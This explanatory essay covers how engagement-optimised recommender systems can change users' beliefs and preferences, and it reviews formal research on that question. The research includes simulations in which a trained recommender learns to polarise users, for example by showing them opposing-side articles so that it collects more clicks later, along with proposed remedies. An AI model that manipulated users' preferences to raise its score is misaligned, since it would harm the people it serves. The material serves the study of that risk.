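# How optimisation systems shape public beliefs without anyone intending it

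## Ranking systems, engagement and what "without intent" means

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting how that person will react to them. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X (Twitter until July 2023), choose the next video on YouTube and suggest films on Netflix. Engineers train or tune each system to maximise a number called its objective. On social media, the objective consists mostly of engagement, which means measured reactions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent.

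The large social platforms adopted these ranking systems in the 2010s, and people have argued since about whether they change users' beliefs, desires and views of their political opponents. A common suspicion is that such changes are a by-product of a company's wish to keep people scrolling. Its system finds whatever keeps them scrolling, and if that happens to be anger at the other party, the public may get angrier although nobody at the company wanted it to. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise a newer version of the worry because developers train them partly on users' approval. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system trained to increase clicks, watch time or approval might do so by influencing the users themselves.

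### How a feed ranks posts

Social media platforms measure engagement as a proxy for what they care about more, which is revenue and users who come back. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Nobody can trace revenue or a user's return to the decision to show one person one post at one moment, but platforms can record likes and pauses over videos immediately and in enormous quantities. Engagement is also a proxy for attention, which companies sell to advertisers, so they tune feeds towards long sessions and frequent returns, as another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out.

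The user reaction that a ranking system optimises for affects which content spreads. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time after clickbait thumbnails had spread across the site.

The ranking itself takes a few steps. A fast, crude filter first cuts the available posts to some hundreds or thousands of candidates. A trained model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The estimates rest mainly on records of behaviour: how did people with similar histories react to similar posts? The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. X (2026) prints the formula in the documentation for its "For You" feed:

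score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Predicted blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights there, so they push a post down.

An invented example shows how much hangs on the weights. Two posts compete for the top of one user's feed, and the model has made these predictions:

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with equal weights (1, 1, 1) | Score with weights 1, 15, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
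| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, A scores slightly higher than B. Once the company decides that a comment should count 15 times as much as a like, and a share 30 times, B scores more than twice as high as A. A might be a photograph of a friend's new kitchen and B a taunt about an election, but the arithmetic would be the same whatever they contained. The company chose the weights without choosing B's content.

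Real probabilities are lower than these. Narayanan notes that on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts. But real weights can be just as lopsided. X published its weights in August 2026, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

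JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, explains that these weights multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will act, not a count of what other people have already done. People who divided the −234 weight on reporting a post by the 0.5 weight on a like were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and without a large weight it would hardly affect the ranking. X also adjusts the total afterwards. For instance, an author's second post in the same feed keeps only 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%.

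The weights also change. In 2023 Twitter's documentation valued a reply at 27 retweets and a like at half a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. A reply therefore counted 54 times as much as a like. By August 2026 it counted 10 times as much. In the thread *X AI Algorithm Update*, Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, counted five successive values for the "not interested" penalty between August and early December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. If Mick's reading is right, someone at X revisits the weights every few weeks.

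Engineers mostly avoid choosing which kinds of post ought to do well. Narayanan says that those at Facebook tend to be neutral towards all content that does not break the rules or come close to it, and to trust that the algorithm knows best. Platforms do demote some material, and the list has grown. For everything else, engineers who defer to the data need no opinion on whether taunts should outrank posts about kitchens, so a system can come to rank taunts higher even though nobody who built it prefers them.

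### Three things "without intent" can mean

Sometimes nobody foresees the effect. Some years ago, Black users of Netflix complained that the company seemed to choose thumbnails for them by race, in one case advertising a film with a picture of two minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan finds no contradiction, because viewing histories carry enough information about race for a system to personalise by something very like it without anyone planning it.

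In other cases, designers foresee an effect they do not want. Any team that weights replies heavily can guess that some people will post bait. Mick reports that X has created labels for posts that bait people into replying, with the stated purpose of making the ranking system ignore the replies it predicts for them. Mick could not confirm that this last step was switched on.

A company may also know about the effect and tolerate it. In early 2021, Facebook used surveys to train a model to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world". Posts with wider reach were more likely to be in this category, and Facebook set out to demote the bad ones. The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. In Narayanan's account, nobody wanted the bad posts, but the company cared more about how often people opened the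 app.

The same effect can pass through all of these conditions. It may surprise everyone at launch, appear in an internal study a year later and still be there the year after that. Whether it counts as unintended therefore depends largely on the date in question and on who had read the study by then.

American criminal law has terms for such differences. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures, names four grades of fault, which do not include strict liability. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists the four from most to least culpable. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the top three in a 2023 case about threats, which Ballotpedia's *Counterman v. Colorado* reproduces, and the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy explains the fourth.

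- **Purpose:** the person consciously desires the result.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain to follow.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm.
- **Negligence:** the person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have recognised.
- **Strict liability:** the law holds the person liable for the result without proof of any fault.

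A company that says "We never intended this" denies only that it acted with purpose. If it measured a harmful effect and left its ranking weights unchanged, it may have acted with knowledge or recklessness, depending on how certain the harm was and how good its reasons were for running the risk. If nobody foresaw the effect, the company may still have been negligent, because somebody perhaps should have foreseen it. The Supreme Court observed that the law does not often distinguish knowledge from purpose, and that the gap between those two and recklessness is wider.

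Deliberate propaganda, where somebody picks a message and wants people to believe it, lies at the top of this scale. An owner who tunes a feed for political ends also has a purpose, but pursues it through the ranking. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports that critics have accused Elon Musk, who owns X, of raising the reach of his own account and of accounts close to his views. Many Republicans felt that Twitter held back their posts when Jack Dorsey ran it. These accusations are hard to test from outside. If a feed shows a surplus of one party's posts, somebody may have adjusted the ranking to favour them, or the posts may simply draw more replies. Published code is only a limited help. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said that an earlier release by X lacked the transparency they needed. X has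 since published its weights, but these are only part of the formula, which multiplies each weight by a prediction learned from users' behaviour.

Some researchers also apply the terms "incentive" and "intent" to the software itself. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its score in training, whether or not the system ever learns it. They say a system has intent only if it can be understood as planning towards the result, and they add that none of this relieves designers of responsibility.

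### What studies measure

A claim that feeds "change public beliefs" can refer to several outcomes, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured three of these outcomes on Twitter. The researchers collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users, the ten that the engagement ranking put first and the ten newest from accounts the user followed, and asked the user about every post. The ranked posts expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, which is a finding about what people see. Readers also felt worse about those opponents after reading them, which is a finding about people's immediate feelings.

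The third outcome was what people want, and the answer depends on how it is measured. Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But when Milli and colleagues asked users which posts they wanted to see, the users did not prefer the political posts the ranking had picked. A preference shift is a further step, in which users come to want something different because of what the system showed them.

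Beliefs have to be measured separately, for example by asking people before and after exposure whether crime is rising. The way people treat opponents also needs its own measure, and researchers often use affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

Ranking also affects what people say in public, because writers, like readers, respond to it. Narayanan cites research finding that American politicians became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts drew more attention. Such changes can reach people who have never used the app.

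For any of these outcomes, the main difficulty is separating the effect of a feed from people's choice to use it. If heavy users of a ranked feed hold more extreme views, the feed may have made their views more extreme, or people with extreme views may enjoy the feed more. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets which feed. With enough people, the two groups are then alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the feed.

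Platforms constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests, but most are short. Facebook learned from an unusually long one that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. The deeper limitation, according to Narayanan, is that the method assumes each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. If a ranking change makes politicians nastier, the comparison group reads the nastier politicians too, so the experiment shows no difference between the groups, however large the harm. Narayanan says that measuring such harms this way is impossible even in theory. That may be slightly too strong, because an experimenter could assign whole regions instead of individuals, but people in different regions read each other's posts too.

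Studies usually report effect sizes in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much an outcome typically varies. If people's warmth towards the other party typically varies by 20 points on a 100-point scale, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points. This is a small shift. If the outcome follows a bell curve, it would move someone from the middle to about the 54th percentile.

Standard deviations (SD) make different outcomes look more comparable than they are. Milli and colleagues found 0.24 SD more hostility towards opponents in the ranked posts, and readers felt 0.17 SD worse about opponents. Both figures are based on the spread of ratings in the chronological feed, which shows followed accounts' posts newest first. A 0.17 SD shift in someone's reaction to a post matters much less than the same shift in an attitude that person still holds at the next election.

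No single method traces the whole path from a weight in a ranking formula to a change in someone's beliefs. Formal models can show that an effect is possible, because under stated assumptions a system scores better if it changes its users. Laboratory work shows that training can actually produce this behaviour, at least in the conditions the researchers built. For systems already in use, audits show what a feed presents to people, but measuring how that exposure affects them requires a field experiment with random assignment. None of these methods reveals what anyone at the company intended. Case histories, pieced together from leaked documents, testimony and court files, can show what a company knew and what it did next.

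## Formal models of systems that score better by changing their users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system trained to maximise clicks gets more of them if it learns to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it shows people what they already like to click on. He says people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm gets more clicks by making its users more extreme, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

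A website can get more clicks from a reader whose choices are easier to predict. Suppose a site carries two kinds of article, and a moderate reader clicks on each kind half of the time, depending on a mood that the site cannot observe. Whatever the site recommends, half of its recommendations get a click. If the reader turns partisan, and clicks on one kind 90% of the time and on the other 10%, the site can get a click from 90% of its recommendations by recommending only the favourite kind, even though the reader likes the average article no more than before.

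Russell's argument assumes that recommendations can change what users want, that some of these changes raise the system's score, and that training can produce a system that causes them. Formal models can test the last two assumptions but not the first, because the researcher has to write users' responses into the model. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but was surprised by his claim that existing systems already do.

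### Incentives that stay hidden

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training produces systems that score better by changing their users. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm's own outputs cause in the data it later receives. On a news site, the mix of users may change, for instance when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. Individual users' preferences may also change. People who have seen a fake story once tend to find it more believable afterwards, so they may be more likely to click on similar stories.

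Such shifts can be harmless or even intended. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues worry about a system that is supposed to predict people better but instead makes them easier to predict.

They distinguish between incentives that are *present*, *revealed* and *pursued*. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score, which is the sense used so far. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues it if it actually behaves that way. Machine learning engineers already rely on the difference between present and revealed incentives. A model could score perfectly on its final test by memorising the answers, so that incentive is always present, but engineers hide it by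 keeping the test questions out of the training data.

A recommender system may be in the same position. If some people are easier to predict than others, it would score better by driving the unpredictable ones away. A myopic system, trained only on users' immediate reactions, is not rewarded for having a more predictable audience next month, so the incentive stays hidden. The danger is that engineers will reveal it when they change the training procedure for an unrelated reason.

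### A test with two actions

To see whether this can happen, Krueger and colleagues built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it either defects or cooperates, and its reward depends on that choice and on the one before:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

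In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But the current choice also determines which row applies at the next step. Defecting leads to the upper row, where either action earns 1 less than in the lower row. Constant defection therefore earns −1/2 a step, and constant cooperation earns 0. Cooperating gives up 1/2 now and gains 1 at the next step, so it is the better choice for any learner that gives the next step more than half the weight of the present one. A myopic learner gives the next step no weight and should always defect.

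The names are a little confusing because the designers want the learner to defect. Cooperating with its future self represents accepting fewer clicks today to change users into an audience that is easier to get clicks from later. A learner that is supposed to be myopic fails the test if it cooperates more than it defects.

Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners while they train. They used population-based training, a common method that runs many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed. Engineers use the method to find good settings, and it includes no obvious instruction to think ahead.

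With large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner's own training still pushed it towards defection, but the outer loop compared learners on the reward they earned at the last step of each interval. A learner that usually cooperates has probably also cooperated just before that step, so it tends to score about 0, while one that usually defects scores about −1/2. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator. These learners consist of a single number, the probability of defecting, so they cannot learn to cooperate until the last step and then defect, which would score 1/2. The reward table was the same throughout. Failures were more common when the outer loop selected more often, and when the population was larger and so more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner.

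Krueger and colleagues also got failures without an outer loop, so avoiding outer loops does not guarantee safety. They tried Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, and set it to ignore all future rewards. If the previous move were chosen by coin toss, the estimates would settle at 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner tends to repeat its last move. Most of its experience of defecting therefore comes straight after a defection, where defecting earns −1/2, and most of its experience of cooperating comes after cooperation, where cooperating earns 0. The two estimates can end up almost equal, and in three of five runs the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though it was set to ignore the future rewards that cooperation brings.

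Companies also select among systems by hand. A platform that tries several versions of its ranking and keeps whichever has the highest engagement after a month is running something like an outer loop, even if each version predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not model this, and real A/B tests are mostly short and noisy, so the resemblance shows only that this kind of selection could reveal a hidden incentive.

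### The simulated news recommender

The two-action test is deliberately tiny and has no users. To model something closer to a feed, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with several types of user and several types of article. At each step, the program draws a user, picking loyal types more often. The recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. That type of user then becomes more or less loyal depending on how interesting they found the top article, and their interest in its topic always goes up.

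The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. With population-based training added, it became accurate sooner. Users' interests and the mix of users changed faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that drift is built into this simulation. Users grow fonder of whatever they see, so any recommender that works will change them. To test whether the outer loop adds drift beyond what comes with greater accuracy, they compared recommenders at equal levels of accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, the recommenders with an outer loop caused less drift than the ordinary ones, but above 60% they caused more. They suggest that only fairly strong systems can pick up on the incentive, which would mean that a weak system's good behaviour is little evidence of how its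 successors will behave.

They also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes its users easier to predict then moves on before it can benefit, and another learner benefits instead. In the tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the population was small and selection was very frequent. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

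Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran a version of the simulation and found a plausible reason why context swapping finished with more drift than doing nothing. Moving between environments slows learning at first, so users drift less, but the variety eventually makes the recommender more accurate. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same favourite topics, and in this simulation that repetition changes them. Farquhar and colleagues also tried recommending articles at random, and users' interests still drifted somewhat, which a remedy aimed at incentives cannot prevent.

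### Reading incentives from a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for incentives using only a diagram of what affects what. Simulating every proposed design would be slow, and each simulation would cover only the numbers put into it. In these causal influence diagrams, squares represent the system's decisions, diamonds the score it maximises and circles everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. For a recommender, one arrow runs from the posts it shows to the user's clicks, because people click on interesting posts. Another path runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and then to the clicks.

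The second route matters because of a theorem by Everitt and colleagues. They say that a system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. Their definition separates a decision's effects by imagining, for example, a user who sees one post but has the opinions they would have formed after reading a different one. If that changes the expected number of clicks under every optimal way of recommending, the system has an incentive to control opinions. The theorem is that some choice of numbers for a diagram produces such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the score.

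The criterion is easy to use, but it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A path through users' opinions counts the same whether it adds one click in a million or doubles the number of clicks. Whoever applies the criterion must also know which arrows to draw. Carroll and colleagues note in their paper on manipulation that the right variables are often unclear, partly because nobody has a clean way to separate a person's preferences from their beliefs.

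*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applied these diagrams to systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to maximise their total reward over many steps. It begins with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, but probably only Alice will click on an article about federal politics. A diagram that contains only the click records therefore omits the user's actual interests. Recommendations can affect those interests, and interests affect later clicks, so the system's decisions can affect its score by changing what the user is interested in.

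Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for raising a system's reward by influencing its users' interests, and they define it in two stages. Tampering is *learnable* if influencing users' interests would raise the expected reward. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations could not change anybody's interests. The definition is useful because it does not require attributing intentions to a program, but comparing the results of training under these two conditions is only possible in a simulation.

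Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a system that makes 30 recommendations to each user, drawing on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Based on research on polarisation, Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that showing partisans articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

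A long-horizon system might use this effect because it can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article raised the strong left user's click rate on left-wing articles by a tenth (an invented figure). Seven of them would take that rate from 40% to the limit of 75%. Over 30 recommendations, a system that always recommends left-wing articles would get an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. One that starts with seven right-wing articles would get 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18. A myopic system would never start this way, because each right-wing article is less likely to be clicked than a left-wing one shown in its place.

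The trained system used a very similar strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, apparently to identify their political leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, when these users had become more partisan, it showed them articles they liked. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't use the strategy on centrists because it could not polarise them in this simulation. The strategy also carried over to types of user that were absent from training.

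But tampering earned the system little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude policy that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the best-performing source, and it earned similar rewards. They find this alarming because repeated training kept converging on the manipulative strategy even though a roughly equal alternative existed. It could also be encouraging, since it suggests that a company might give up tampering without losing much. I would not draw a strong conclusion either way, because the crude policy also polarises partisans, though by accident. About a third of its random recommendations come from the side opposed to the user.

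### Cutting the route through the user's mind

Designers can perhaps remove an incentive by removing the route in the diagram that it depends on. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model fitted to the user's original preferences to make the predictions. The system then cannot raise its score by changing the user, because the model does not change when the user does.

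*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that engineers usually fit a click model to records of past behaviour, and those records include people whom earlier recommendations had already changed. If outrage in the morning makes people click more in the afternoon, the model may learn this and reward the system for causing outrage. This would bring back the incentive without changing the diagram. Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem and suggested training the model on posts offered one at a time. Still, if two systems with different incentives can share a diagram, nobody can use the diagram alone to certify that a system is safe.

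A frozen model also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics of their own accord. A system that kept using the old model would continue to withhold political articles, which would serve that person poorly. To avoid this, designers would need to distinguish changes the system caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

Farquhar and colleagues generalise the idea with what they call path-specific objectives. Their method first marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. Political beliefs are an example. The system then scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. Effects that don't pass through the delicate part count as usual.

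In one example, a robot has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary reward-maximising robot does so. With a path-specific objective, the robot calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short route without stopping to help, which shows how much the method leaves out. The method removes the system's incentive to change people without requiring it to keep them as they are. That would suit a news feed, whose readers should be able to change their minds.

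In the simulated news site, path-specific objectives reduced but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to damage it. They think political preferences might be fairly stable, since people already live among competing influences. But they also describe a case where these preferences would not be stable, because the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them. A myopic system would then change the user through feedback, even with no incentive to do so.

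### Natural preference shifts

To separate a system's influence on users from ordinary change, a remedy needs an account of how users would change without that influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to supply one in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They also wanted to replace hand-written rules about users with a model learned from data, so that a company could estimate, before launching a new recommender, how it would change people.

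Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a vector (a list of numbers), *u*ₜ, and each item as another vector, *x*. The user's engagement with an item is the dot product *x*·*u*ₜ, which is large when the two vectors point in the same direction. Because *u*ₜ can't be observed directly, they assume that people usually choose the items they like better, with some randomness. They then train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model learns to estimate each user's next preferences so that the choices these imply match the ones the user actually made. To test a new recommender, they use the model to simulate a user's choice, add it to the history, estimate the preferences that follow, and repeat.

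To judge the result, Carroll and colleagues compare the preferences a recommender produces with a set of "safe" ones:

D = Σₜ E[ *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

E is the average over the items the user might pick. The formula measures how much less the user would have enjoyed the items they chose if their preferences had developed in the safe way. Suppose preferences are directions on a circle, with all lists of length one. If a recommender moves a user from 130° to 80° and the user picks an item at 80°, the engagement is 1. With the user's original preferences, it would have been the cosine of 50°, or 0.64, so this step adds 0.36 to the distance. Moving the same user to 270° and serving an item there would add 1.77, because the user would have disliked that item with their original preferences.

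Carroll and colleagues defined "safe" in two ways, as the preferences the user started with and as *natural preference shifts*, the way preferences would develop if the user saw random recommendations.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users choose less randomly when their preferences lie in certain regions, so a system scores better by shifting their preferences there. The table gives the average totals for 1,000 simulated users. The researchers trained the "penalised" systems to do well on all three measures at once.

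| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Same choices, judged by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Same choices, judged by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by moving users into one part of the space. Its users ended up choosing things they would have slightly disliked if the system had not changed their preferences. The ordinary myopic system pushed people the same way, but less. Overall, Carroll and colleagues rate the long-horizon system 35% worse than the myopic one, which they rate 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon one.

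Those percentages compare the sums in the bottom row, which the penalised systems were trained on, so their good results are unsurprising. The distance formula is more informative. Subtracting the third row from the first gives a distance from natural preferences of 8.58 for the long-horizon system, 3.70 for the myopic one and 0.71 for the penalised long-horizon one. The penalty kept the long-horizon system much closer to natural preferences, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this 30% loss slight, though few companies would. Compared with the myopic system, the loss is only about 8%.

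All of this depends on whether drift under random recommendations should count as natural. Carroll and colleagues use it as a stand-in for how people would change if they had access to all content and could take it in without anyone selecting it for them. Nobody can observe people in that situation, but random recommendations at least remove the recommender's power to choose.

I think a random feed is a weak baseline for a real platform. It draws from whatever people have uploaded, and writers adapt to the ranking. If they have learned over the years to write angry posts, a random feed will contain angry posts too, and the method would classify the resulting change in readers as natural. A random feed is also unlike life without a recommender, in which people read newspapers, follow their friends and search for things on purpose. Random exposure has effects of its own, as the drift under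 random recommendations in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation shows. Their path-specific method has the same problem, because it also needs a default, and one of the defaults they tried was random recommendation.

The alternative, treating the user's initial preferences as safe, is worse in one respect. Carroll and colleagues point out in the manipulation paper that people change without being manipulated, often for the better, and that a news feed has to change its readers' beliefs to keep them informed.

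Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to the whole approach because knowing what caused a preference does not settle whether the change was welcome. Some people are glad that a recommender got them into something new, while others enjoy what they watch but wish they didn't. In their view, a system therefore has to learn which preferences users want to have. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and so would welcome a recommender that helped. They suggest that systems could warn users how a recommendation may change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn about content. They concede that a system might respond by changing which preferences people want to have, which would recreate the problem at that level.

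Carroll and colleagues need the baseline only to flag shifts that deserve a closer look, and they expect false alarms. It seems adequate for that purpose, because a recommender is worth investigating if its users end up very different from how random posts would have left them, even if the difference turns out to be good. The baseline will miss harms that a random feed would also cause.

### Simulated users and real ones

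The main objection to this literature is that its users are invented. In one simulation people grow fonder of whatever they see, in another they become partisan when they read the other side, and in a third they shift towards more convenient preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapted that last rule from an economic theory, and they say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users. These models show that Russell's conclusion follows from his premises, but not how far a real feed can change a real person or whether the extra clicks would justify the effort.

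zdgroff doubted the last point in particular. Changing people is hard, so any gain in predictability should be tiny compared with the gain from simply showing users what they already like. Another participant in the thread, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation for extreme feeds: people click on extreme political content, so a click-maximiser supplies it. That content may then make them more extreme. The outcome is the same as in Russell's story, but the radicalisation plays no part in explaining why training chose the content.

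A participant called nora replied that if preferences are malleable, and algorithms are strong enough to detect this, the pressure Russell describes must be strong. That is true, but the sceptics doubt both conditions. SamClarke questioned whether it matters if the algorithm radicalises people "intentionally", given that changing them may be a good way to score well in training. It may not matter to somebody worried about the damage, but it matters a good deal to somebody choosing a remedy. If the algorithm promotes extreme posts because they get clicks today, path-specific objectives and shorter horizons will achieve little, and the company needs to change what it counts as success.

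reallyeli also proposed a way to tell the explanations apart. Offer the system two items, one likely to get a click and one less likely to get a click but more polarising for those who do. A system that only chases immediate clicks will choose the first. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system faced much the same choice, and it showed left-wing users right-wing articles that they seldom clicked on. If a deployed recommender made that kind of sacrifice, it would be strong evidence for Russell's mechanism.

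It is uncertain whether deployed systems plan far enough ahead to score better by changing their users. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube and Meta have led notable work on reinforcement learning for recommendation, with significant gains in real-world performance. A participant in zdgroff's thread pointed to a Facebook experiment that used reinforcement learning to adjust notifications. Using that method implies at least some short-term planning, but it is unclear whether a myopic algorithm would have done as well.

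Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that, in a study of X users, the better the algorithm got at interpreting users' behaviour, the further its selections drifted from what they cared about. Milli and colleagues found a similar gap for political posts on Twitter. This gap fits reallyeli's explanation at least as well as Russell's, because an algorithm can count outrage as interest without changing anyone's preferences.

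Carroll and colleagues' method most directly answers the objection that the users are invented, since in principle it can learn from real records how people change. In their tests, the learned model ranked recommenders in the right order but overestimated the scores of the bad ones. It gave an unpenalised long-horizon system a total score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The researchers knew the true figure only because the users were simulated. With real people, they could check the predicted choices but never the preferences behind them, and two different accounts of somebody's preferences can predict the same clicks. They would also need the platform's permission to study its effects properly, and Carroll and colleagues observe in the manipulation paper that companies rarely give it when the findings might damage their reputation.

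## Formal models in which belief effects arise from impulse, feedback and competition

A feed can change its users even if the system behind it takes no account of how its choices will affect them. Formal models describe three ways this can happen. The system may treat users' impulses as their preferences, users' tastes may drift towards whatever they are shown, and writers may change their work to suit the ranking.

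### Impulse mistaken for preference

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. Platforms reason like this host when they treat longer sessions as a sign of happier users. To show that this mistake can arise without greed, Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to make its users better off. It cannot observe how well off they are, so it maximises session length instead.

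The model divides each user into a reflective self and an impulsive one. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability *q*, which comes to 1/(1−*q*) items on average. Each of these items is worth *v* and costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user ought to leave. But each item also has a probability *p* of triggering an impulse to see one more, and the user cannot leave until the impulse fails. This adds *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, which still cost *W* each and are worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". The totals are:

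session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

net benefit = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

If someone opens an app to see a single item, *q* is 0. The session then averages 2 items when *p* is 0.5 and 10 when *p* is 0.9. Because the user wanted the first item, the average number of unwanted items rises from 1 to 9, so the harm grows faster than the session length.

In the next example, also with invented numbers, a user wants five items on average (*q* = 0.8). Each item is worth 3, less 1 for the user's time.

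| Moreishness (*p*) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 if the user came | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the reflective self stays away. Engineers who kept raising *p* would see engagement rise with each change, then collapse when the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the longest sessions it can achieve leave the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

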